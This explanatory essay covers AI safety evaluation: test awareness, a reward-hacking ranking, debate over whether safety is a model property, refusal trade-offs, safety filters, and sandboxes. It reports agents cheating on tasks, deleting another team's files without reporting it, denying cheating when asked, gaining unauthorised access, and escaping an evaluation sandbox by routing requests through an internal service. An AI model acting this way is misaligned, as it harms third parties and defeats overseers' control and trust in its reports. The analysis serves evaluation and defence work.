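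Detection is only a problem if it changes behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that presenting a request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. They also made 140 comparisons using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Changing the framing had a statistically significant effect in 21 of these, with compliance rising by up to 30 points. If they used the usual 5% threshold without correcting for the number of comparisons, about seven significant results would be expected by chance. Framing therefore seems to have a large effect on some models and little effect on most.

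The main worry is that models behave better in tests, so that the results overstate their safety. But if a model refuses less when it takes a request as hypothetical, a test may make it look more dangerous than it is in use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that different kinds of awareness of being tested, as expressed in models' written reasoning, have different effects. For example, reasoning that treats the situation as a test of capabilities predicts compliance. Testers therefore can't tell from an overall rate of awareness which way to correct a score, and the paper recommends reporting how often each kind of framing occurs.

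A policy that is moderately good at recognising tests can hide a rare failure from a large set of tests, but not a common one. Suppose a policy never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails in 1 task per 100. If it overlooks a fraction u of 10,000 tests, it should fail about 100u times. To have even a 5% chance of passing every test, it must recognise at least 97% of them. If its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, it needs to recognise only 70% for the same chance.

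This calculation assumes that the policy is equally likely to recognise each test. But the most dangerous behaviour might appear only when there is a rare and tempting opportunity, which is hard to stage convincingly. If the policy recognised exactly those tests, more testing wouldn't reveal the behaviour. Suppose that before testing there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that tests never trigger, a 49% chance that it fails visibly in 1 task per 1,000, and a 50% chance that it is safe. After 10,000 clean tests, the visible flaw is almost ruled out and the chance that the model is safe has risen to about 98%. The chance of the hidden flaw has also risen, to about 2%, because the tests provide no evidence against it.

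Developers can support this premise by showing that a model lacks the abilities it would need to behave differently in tests, as Google DeepMind tries to do with its evaluations of stealth and situational awareness. This approach becomes harder to rely on as models improve. Developers can also support the premise by making tests more realistic or comparing the results with records of real use.

### Scores that rank models

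Many buyers need to choose between models, which doesn't require an exact failure rate in use. A test with some unrealistic features may still rank the models correctly. Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark, published in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that testers repeated each variant five times. It also describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

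| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom of this ranking is far too large to be due to sampling chance, but small differences could be. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so we can't tell from this test whether it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. If each scenario had five runs, 0.8% would be one cheating run out of 125, and the upper bound on Astra's rate would be nearly 4%. Not all the published scores fit a total of 125 runs, but the models near the top of the ranking can't have had many cheating runs.

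The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A customer whose work resembles the scenario where the first model always cheats should strongly prefer the second model.

The ranking also covers only one kind of failure, cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably choose a model that did worse on cheating. Gray Swan may also have a conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

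AISI's cybersecurity evaluations of five models allow a similar comparison with more runs. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. If the runs were independent, chance could explain the gap between the two OpenAI models but not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

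### Refuting a claim of safety

Tests are better at showing that a policy is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Confirming that a policy meets this limit at the 95% confidence level takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. But two failures in the first 1,000 tests are strong evidence that the policy exceeds the limit, because a policy within it would fail that often less than 0.5% of the time.

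Disproving a claim that a policy is safe also takes fewer assumptions than establishing it. One environment in which the risk is too high is enough, and it doesn't have to be typical of real use as long as it belongs to the class of environments that the claim covers. A failure still counts if the policy detected that it was being tested, unless it failed because it classified the situation as a harmless exercise.

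Several AI models took unauthorised actions during tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A faulty configuration in an outside evaluator's environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AISI, which had deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents based on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions in the same AISI test.

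Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two are faults in the policy. The testers had switched off Claude's cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often the product customers use would do the same. They do show that the model by itself doesn't always stay within its limits when given such a task and internet access.

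There are strong reasons to keep testing policies, even though passing the tests proves little. A test suite costs far less than an accident, and anyone with access to two models can run the same suite on both. Developers can also use the failures it finds to stop a bad release and work out what to fix.

### Looking inside the policy

Interpretability research studies a model's weights and activations to learn how it produces its outputs. It offers evidence that behavioural tests lack, because two policies can agree on every test for different reasons and still disagree on a new input. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right behave the same whenever the coin is at the right-hand end. If researchers could show from the second agent's internals that the coin does not affect its movements, they could predict its failure without building a level with the coin somewhere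 else. Such evidence is most useful for claims about a wide class of environments, where it can help extend test results to the majority that nobody will ever test.

Interpretability could also help with evaluation awareness. Researchers can look for activations that represent being tested, suppress them, and run the evaluation again. If the model then behaves worse, the original score was too good. If nothing changes, that is some evidence that the model wasn't behaving well just for the test, but the model may also represent being tested in another way, and suppressing activations may disturb something else. Nayan and colleagues found that a model's ability to detect tests, the change in its behaviour and researchers' control over the effect vary independently. Suppressing the signal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as it does in use.

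A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its activations, but it is an incomplete record. 茄子 reports that in AISI's study, models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked them, and analysing their reasoning didn't identify every case.

Evidence from inside the model is also subject to the second premise. Researchers identify a mechanism in one particular set of weights, so after fine-tuning they have to check that it is still there and still has the same function. Identifying a mechanism also doesn't usually show how often it fails. If researchers found the part of the charity's agent that recognises confidential records, they would have good reason to expect it to protect records in formats that the tests left out, but they would still need behavioural tests to estimate its failure rate.

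## The argument that a model cannot be safe on its own

One objection to the policy view is that, for many harms, nothing in the model determines whether its output will hurt anyone. Better tests and interpretability would not answer this objection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made it in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They thought the assumption that safety is a property of the model was so common in AI that hardly anyone stated it. In their view, this assumption explained why companies spent so much on testing models before release and why policymakers were looking for an amount of training compute above which a model becomes dangerous.

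### The argument in steps

Narayanan and Kapoor don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on its context, such as who uses it and for what.
2. The model often has no access to that context, and a person who means harm can withhold it.
3. A model that refuses every request that might serve a harmful purpose must therefore refuse many harmless requests.
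4. So the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

Their first example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful file or web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and include a link to click, as many ordinary work emails do. The malicious part is the page or the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives. They conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

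Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask about is general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could be useful for disinformation. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

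### The cost of refusing when misuse is rare

To illustrate step 3, suppose a model receives a million requests for persuasive emails, 1,000 of them from phishers. Half of the phishing requests contain some suspicious feature, and so do 5% of the honest ones.

| Policy | Phishing requests refused | Honest requests refused | Honest refusals per phishing refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 |
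| Refuse half at random | 500 | 499,500 | 999 |
| Refuse if the feature is present | 500 | 49,950 | about 100 |

If phishing and honest requests look exactly alike, any rule for refusing them does no better than chance and still refuses 999 honest people for every phisher. A clue that helps tell them apart lowers that ratio, but even a fairly good one leaves about 100 honest people refused for every phisher.

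Whether that price is worth paying depends on the harm. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the model has in view. Let H be the harm that a refusal would prevent and C the cost of refusing an honest user. Refusing is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or H/C > (1 − p)/p.

Without a clue to the requester's intent, refusing makes sense only if a phishing email is at least 999 times as bad as a refused honest email. That is doubtful, since most phishing emails fail and a lot of honest work depends on email. But for an attack that could kill thousands of people, H/C could be in the millions, and it would make sense to refuse a narrow set of the most dangerous questions even if nearly everyone who asks them is honest.

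Steps 1 to 3 therefore don't establish step 4 without a premise about downsides. Phishing is a favourable case for the argument.

### Exceptions and a correction

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, including non-malicious misuse, such as a student getting a model to do homework when the model can't detect that the task is homework. They think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents, biases and attacks through malicious inputs. They exclude people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense.

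They also accept a few exceptions within misuse, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and memorised copyrighted text. Context doesn't matter for these outputs, so a model can refuse them without turning away anyone who had a good reason to ask.

The first version of the essay also gave non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception. A reader pointed out that it was an example of the rule, because the model has no information about whether the person in the picture has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the text, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off and that many developers make it.

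Whether an intimate image is harmful depends entirely on context, but the inequality above explains why the model is still a sensible place to prevent the harm. Suppose one in ten requests for such images concerns somebody who hasn't consented. A blanket refusal then turns away nine honest users for each harmful one, rather than 999, and those nine lose much less than people who can't get help with any email.

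### Where safety resides and where to act

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment context. Choosing between them takes skill, and O'Keefe considers it unhelpful to make blanket statements that rule out either one.

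The two titles contradict each other, but the two claims are mostly compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor's title is about what safety depends on, while O'Keefe defines "model property" by where it makes sense to act. Even if safety depends on both the policy and its environment, changing either one can reduce the risk.

The invented coding agent P wrongly deletes files without asking in 1 task per 1,000. In setting B, where a human reviews requests and there are no backups, its risk is 0.001. Training P to ask before every deletion would let the reviewer stop 99% of the mistakes, reducing the risk to 0.00001. Adding backups that restore 99% of the files would have the same effect. The choice depends on who can make each change and what it costs. A developer can retrain P once for all customers, but a customer without access to the weights can only add backups.

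Step 2 supports acting outside the model in the phishing case partly because more information is available there. An email provider can scan the attachment and compare the link with a list of malicious sites, which the model that wrote the message could not do. For an image that is harmful in itself, the model already has all the information it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and making misuse harder for casual offenders. They still disagree with O'Keefe about how often the model is the best place to intervene, which has to be settled separately for each kind of harm.

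Neither question determines who should pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe in safety as a model property partly because it would be convenient if a company could check its model before release and be liable only if its guarantees failed. They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, even where someone else can best defend against the harmful uses.

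### Watching accounts instead of prompts

Developers themselves run some of the defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor favour one of these, reviewing an account's history for signs of misuse, which they call a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. Human analysts can take their time, and they may have hundreds of queries from the account to examine, as well as evidence of an actual attack.

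Another example with invented numbers shows how much an account's history helps. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an offender, and a weak warning sign appears in 20% of an offender's queries and 5% of anyone else's. If the developer refused every query with this sign, it would stop a fifth of the harmful queries, but over 99% of the refused queries would come from honest users. Suppose the developer instead waits for 100 queries from each account and investigates the accounts with at least 13 warnings. If the warnings are independent, this finds about 97% of the offenders and flags about 0.15% of the other accounts, so roughly 40% of the investigated accounts belong to offenders.

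The drawback is that the offender has already made 100 queries. This kind of monitoring suits harms that build up over time, such as a long phishing campaign, better than harms a single answer could cause. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted in 2024 that developers had published little about how well such monitoring worked.

### Marginal risk

A refusal prevents harm only if the user can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. In the inequality, H should count only the harm that a refusal prevents. If 95% of the refused phishers would produce the email by other means, H falls to a twentieth of its former value. Refusing all emails would then be worthwhile only if a phishing email were about 20,000 times as bad as a refused honest one.

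With colleagues, they applied this approach to models with publicly available weights. They found that the marginal risk was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial for non-consensual intimate imagery.

Comparing each model only with what is already available can hide a steady rise in risk. If every release raised the risk by 5% over the previous one, 15 releases would more than double it, even though each release might look acceptable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn of this compounding in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the latest increase.

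### Agents with more context

In most of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, a model answers a request without knowing its context. Many agents in 2026 can read a user's files, emails and earlier conversations, and they often carry out a whole job themselves. An agent that both writes the email and builds the web page has the evidence that the model in the phishing example lacked. If what it reads is 1,000 times as likely to appear in a phishing job as in an honest one, the probability of phishing rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. Refusing such jobs would then mean refusing only about one honest job for each phishing job.

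A person who means harm still decides what the agent reads. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an attack may consist of individually harmless tasks, and that only the attacker's own software contains the plan that combines them. Extra context therefore helps most with honest users, who have little reason to hide it, and with careless offenders. A model that can recognise honest work doesn't have to refuse as much of it, which reduces the downside of step 3 but doesn't solve the problem of a careful attacker.

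Most safety evaluations wouldn't detect this gain, because they test isolated prompts, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to relying on context is that a model would need extensive access to the user's personal information to judge intentions well. This would violate the security principle of least privilege, which is that each component should have only the access it needs, and would create new opportunities to steal data. The objection is weaker when people have already given an agent such access for their work, because the danger exists whether or not the model also uses the information to judge requests. But it is a good reason not to grant more access only to improve safety. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database did so with an access token that its task didn't require.

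### Harm without a harmful user

The argument from hidden context assumes that the user knows something the model doesn't. In cases of misalignment, the model can know something the user doesn't. Raghavan and Schneier, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The request was harmless, but the agent itself chose a harmful method, and it had the relevant facts when it did so.

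Step 3 fails here as well. A model can refuse to cancel strangers' reservations without turning down any honest requests to book a class, because it can report that the class is full. Training the model to behave this way has almost none of the downside that makes refusing emails so unattractive.

The gym could also act outside the model by changing its booking software so that one customer can't cancel another's place, which would stop people as well as agents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this kind of protection in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they say that the primary defence against misalignment, too, lies downstream of the model. They give two main reasons. Stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure work against an attack whether a person or an AI system starts it. Organisations would also require a system to perform well in less critical work before trusting it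 with consequential decisions. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero.

The second reason looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had given the models access to that company, and they gained it before any release. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) had already objected to treating AI like an ordinary product for similar reasons. Regulators prevent harm from ordinary products by keeping them off the market until they pass tests, but an AI system might seek influence that nobody gave it while its developers are still testing it.

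The incident gives the first reason some support. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced it had detected an autonomous attack, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. So the target's defences detected the attack, though they didn't prevent it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes the view that control without alignment is enough. One argument for this reply is that outside defences have to work every time an agent tries something harmful. If they stop 99% of attempts, about 10 in 1,000 will succeed, and that share may rise as agents become more capable. This problem doesn't arise if the model has no tendency to make such attempts.

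### When the weights are public

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2024 that if most defences have to be outside the model, open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. That holds for defences run by third parties, such as email scanners, but not for the developer's own filters and account monitoring, which work only while the developer is running the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

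A developer also can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

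Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once a model's weights are public. For a released model, it therefore seems that safety must be a property of the trained policy. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models that is itself affected by this conclusion.

But those safeguards may not last. Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it to, and people can also remove it on purpose. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to assess the range of versions others could make from a model, as well as the one they release. They also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than one its developer hosts.

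### Safeguards that start in training

The most durable known safeguard for open-weight models is to leave hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. This is a change to the learning algorithm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a study in which a model pretrained without text related to biological hazards was more than 10 times as resistant to later acquiring hazardous biological capabilities as one with safeguards added after pretraining.

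In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by both filtering out a subject and actively suppressing it during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a test case. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training text as one trained with filtering alone.

We can infer little about the final cost from these multiples, because 20 times a small cost can still be small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering was moderately effective in the specialised biological models it studied, but that people with the relevant data could reverse it with modest effort. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that keeping harmful material out of the training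 data can't by itself guarantee how long a safeguard will last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls protections built into open models promising but early-stage, which still seems fair.

Step 3 also applies to filtering, because a model that never learned a subject can't help anyone with it, whatever their purpose. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and beneficial skills are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computer systems. One partial solution is to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. Maiwald and colleagues note that a developer can then give trusted users a model with that knowledge and everyone else a model without it.

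### Cybersecurity and the months between models

The finding that marginal risk in cybersecurity was low applied to the models of early 2024 and is now out of date as a general guide. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict AI's offensive abilities to benign users.

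Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* contrasts hosted models with open-weight ones. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, which runs on private servers where teams look for misuse around the clock, but attackers can get open-weight models that are nearly as capable, and nobody is watching how they use them.

Some advocates of open models have also become more worried. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a defence of open models, already conceded that the cyber risk was less hypothetical than earlier fears about GPT-4. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI models' cyber risks started to materialise. These disclosures don't show how much open models contributed, and defenders disclose vulnerabilities so that people can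 fix them. Still, calling the marginal risk low today would be hard to justify without a new assessment.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to concerns of this kind in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They accept that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and treat this as a reason to rely less on restricting models. If restrictions provide only a few months' delay, they argue, the priority should be resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and that defenders made good use of these tools, which were freely available. They still expect a rough transition, in which schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences will be at real risk.

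A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. For Tse and colleagues, the acceptable level of capability also depends on how resilient society is at the time, so the same weights could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable once enough systems have been repaired.

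Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government's record on this is underwhelming. Even if a hospital's own network is the best place to stop an attack, patients are no safer until someone pays to secure it.

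## Guarantees that hold whatever the policy does

Email scanners and account reviews lower the risk from a model but don't rule out harm. In robotics, safety filters replace a policy's unsafe actions with safe ones. Under the right conditions, this makes the risk R(π, E) zero for every policy π, including one that is untrained or whose actions are chosen to cause an accident.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind and shows that the protection need not make the agent worse at its task.

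### A robot near an edge

A robot moves in whole steps towards the edge of a platform. Each turn it changes its speed by at most 1 and then advances by its new speed. It fails if it goes past the edge.

If the robot is two steps from the edge at speed 1 and accelerates, it reaches the edge at speed 2. It is still on the platform, but it can slow only to speed 1 on the next turn, which takes it over the edge. A filter that checked only whether the next position was on the platform would allow the acceleration that makes the fall unavoidable.

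Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by adding two definitions to that of the failure set, which here is every position past the edge:

- The maximal safe set contains every state from which some way of acting is certain to avoid failure forever. A robot at speed v that brakes as hard as it can will travel another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 steps, so its state is in the set if the edge is at least that far away.
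- A perfect filter replaces an action if it could take the state out of the maximal safe set, and leaves all other actions alone.

If the robot's new speed is w, it moves w steps and then needs w(w − 1)/2 more to stop. The filter therefore allows speed w only if the edge is at least w(w + 1)/2 steps away.

| Steps to the edge | Fastest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 1 |
| 3–5 | 2 |
| 6–9 | 3 |
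| 10–14 | 4 |

At two steps the limit is 1, so the filter forbids the acceleration.

Suppose a policy always accelerates, and the robot starts at rest ten steps from the edge. Without a filter, the robot moves at speeds 1, 2, 3 and 4, reaches the edge, and falls on the fifth turn. With a filter that substitutes the nearest allowed speed, it moves at speeds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 1, then stops exactly at the edge. No safe policy could get there in fewer than six turns, because a safe robot has to start and finish at speed 1, and the furthest it can then go in five turns is 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 steps.

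### The theorem and its assumptions

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the filter passes it on or replaces it, and the agent observes what happens next. They prove three things about learning in this filtered environment:

1. The state never leaves the maximal safe set, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries during training.
2. If a learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge in ordinary problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards, it also converges in the filtered environment.
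3. If a policy is close to the best possible in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives a result equally close to that of the best policy that never fails.

The first part follows almost directly from the definitions, since each run starts inside the safe set and the filter never passes an action that could take the system out of it. The second holds because the filtered environment still has fixed rules and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply to it. The third holds because a perfect filter outputs exactly the safe actions, so choosing the best action through the filter is the same as choosing the best safe action.

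The third part addresses a common complaint about filters. Earlier studies had reported that a policy unaware of its filter may waste time by repeatedly proposing unsafe actions that the filter overrides. An agent trained with the filter learns what its proposals actually lead to, much as some learners in the off-switch experiments learned to plan around interruptions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as an agent trained with the safety limits in mind.

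Besides some technical conditions, the theorem makes three assumptions. Every training run must start in the maximal safe set. The rules of the environment and the rewards must not change over time. A perfect filter must exist, and it must not change either.

Only the third part of the theorem needs the filter to be as permissive as possible. A filter that held the robot to speed 1 and stopped it at the edge would be just as safe, but the robot would take ten turns instead of six.

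The guarantee applies to the policy and filter together. With the filter, the reckless policy does as well as any safe policy, but it has never learned to brake, so a robot that runs it without the filter will fall. Training with a filter can therefore produce a policy that is more dangerous without the filter than one that had to learn caution.

The guarantee also requires certainty. Suppose the robot's brakes fail at random in 1 turn out of 100. A robot ten steps from the edge at speed 1 would fall only if its brakes failed 11 times in a row, a chance of 1 in 10²². That isn't zero, so the state is outside the maximal safe set. The same is true of every state in which the robot is moving, so a perfect filter would never let it move.

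### Two filters for a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated environments. In one, a car has to reach a goal without hitting a wall or any of four pillars. In the other, the car gets more reward for driving quickly around a circle and must not cross the surrounding walls.

Exact methods for calculating the safe set don't scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have 40 in one task and 72 in the other. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate which states were safe, along with a fallback policy to take over in an emergency. They used these to build two filters:

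- The value-based filter trusts the network's estimate of whether the car is safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no safety violations in either task in any of five training runs, which lasted 100,000 steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task. The value-based filter let some violations through because its estimates contained errors, but it let through fewer than occurred with either of two comparison methods that had no filter. One ended an episode after a crash, and the other limited the expected cost of violations. With either filter, the car's final performance was at least as good as with the comparison methods, and in the circle task it was clearly best with the rollout-based filter.

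These results fit the theorem well, but the count of zero covers only the training of the policy that does the task. The fallback policy needed 2 million steps of training in the simulator, 20 times as many as the goal task. The rollout-based filter can also predict the car's path with a simulator of the same world the car drives in. A real car would need a model accurate enough to trust on a wet road with worn tyres.

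### Shields that have to learn

In a closely related method called "shielding", computer scientists derive a monitor from a formal safety requirement and a model of the environment. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out that classical shields are practical only in known environments or for simple requirements. Newer shields learn from experience, but their guarantees are weaker.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits the expected cost of a run instead of forbidding failure. The agent divides a risk budget among its possible actions, and a learned "cost critic" estimates the least cost that could follow from each one. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget on average, a shield substitutes the action with the lowest estimate just often enough to bring the expected cost within the budget.

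Like the race car's cost limit, this bound applies to an average, so it permits risky actions that a classical shield would block. The bound also depends on how accurate the critic is, which is likely to be least accurate early in training, when it has little data from the environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield preserves the best achievable performance only when the environment is deterministic.

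Goodall and Belardinelli aim to keep the probability of ever breaking a requirement below a chosen ε, which they divide among the steps of a run. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, each step might get 0.0001. The shield allows an action only if a backup policy could then keep the risk of failure below that step's share.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | The maximal safe set | No failures, in training or in use |
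| RECREG, exact mode | All the transition probabilities | Failure probability at most ε from the start of training |
| RECREG, model-based mode | Data from which to estimate those probabilities | A similar limit, subject to statistical error |
| RECREG, model-free mode | Experience from which to train a safety critic | Convergence to a reliable shield as learning continues |
| PROSH | An accurate cost critic | Expected cost near a chosen limit |

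RECREG can also enforce requirements about the order of events. For instance, an operator might want an agent never to email an outsider after reading donor records, although either action alone is harmless. The method adds a small memory to the state that records whether the agent has read the records, and it counts emailing an outsider as a failure only after the agent has read them. Such rules are closer to what people want for office software than "stay on the platform", but somebody still has to write down each forbidden sequence.

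### Permissions, sandboxes and approvals

Operators limit language model agents in other ways. Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools an agent can use. A sandbox carries out the agent's actions on a virtual computer isolated from other systems. An approval step holds an action until a person or another program accepts it.

Each of these can support an environment claim. For example, "No program in this sandbox can reach the internet" is supposed to be true whatever model is running inside. The general argument for such safeguards is that developers can't yet be confident that a model is aligned, so the safeguards should hold even if it isn't.

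Some of the theorem's assumptions carry over well. An operator can start each task on a clean machine, which is roughly equivalent to starting in the safe set. Stopping is often a good fallback, because an agent that isn't running takes no further actions. One exception is stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database.

Other assumptions don't carry over as well. For the robot, the failure set can be defined by the distance to the edge. Nobody can write a similar formula for phishing emails, which can look exactly like honest ones. Operators therefore choose a failure set they can define, such as "a connection leaves the sandbox". Blocking every connection protects outsiders if the agent can't hurt them without one, but it also prevents most useful work. Once the operator allows some connections, the guarantee no longer covers harm done through them.

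A perfect filter also has to account for every state that an action could lead to. For a command on a computer, that includes the effects of undiscovered software flaws. Worn brakes fail whatever the robot's policy is, but an undiscovered software flaw does nothing until somebody finds it, and a more capable agent will find more of them. A sandbox that has held every agent so far may therefore fail with the next one. In practice, the claim covers only policies up to some level of skill, which the operator may not know.

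Finally, the theorem assumes that no action can change the filter. A sandbox is software running on other software, and an agent that can break into computers may be able to break into the ones that confine it. The operator could include the sandbox in the state and count any damage to it as a failure. But the filter would then need to recognise every action that could damage the sandbox, which again requires knowing about all the undiscovered flaws.

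### OpenAI's isolation and how it failed

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows what can happen when these assumptions are false. OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into software provided for the purpose and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do.

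OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes isolation that depended on several assumptions:

- OpenAI assumed that the agents couldn't reach the internet. It had disabled direct access but let the agents use an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents found ways to make it send requests for them.
- OpenAI assumed that agents working on separate tasks couldn't communicate, but the same service became their message board.
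- OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and relied on it to hold. The agents got past it by combining several flaws that nobody had known about.

The agents also reached the systems that confined them. By July 19 they had gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines.

One shared service undermined both kinds of isolation, which shows why counting barriers can be misleading. An escape that has to get through three barriers, each of which fails 1% of the time, has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding if the failures are independent, but a 1% chance if a single flaw opens all three.

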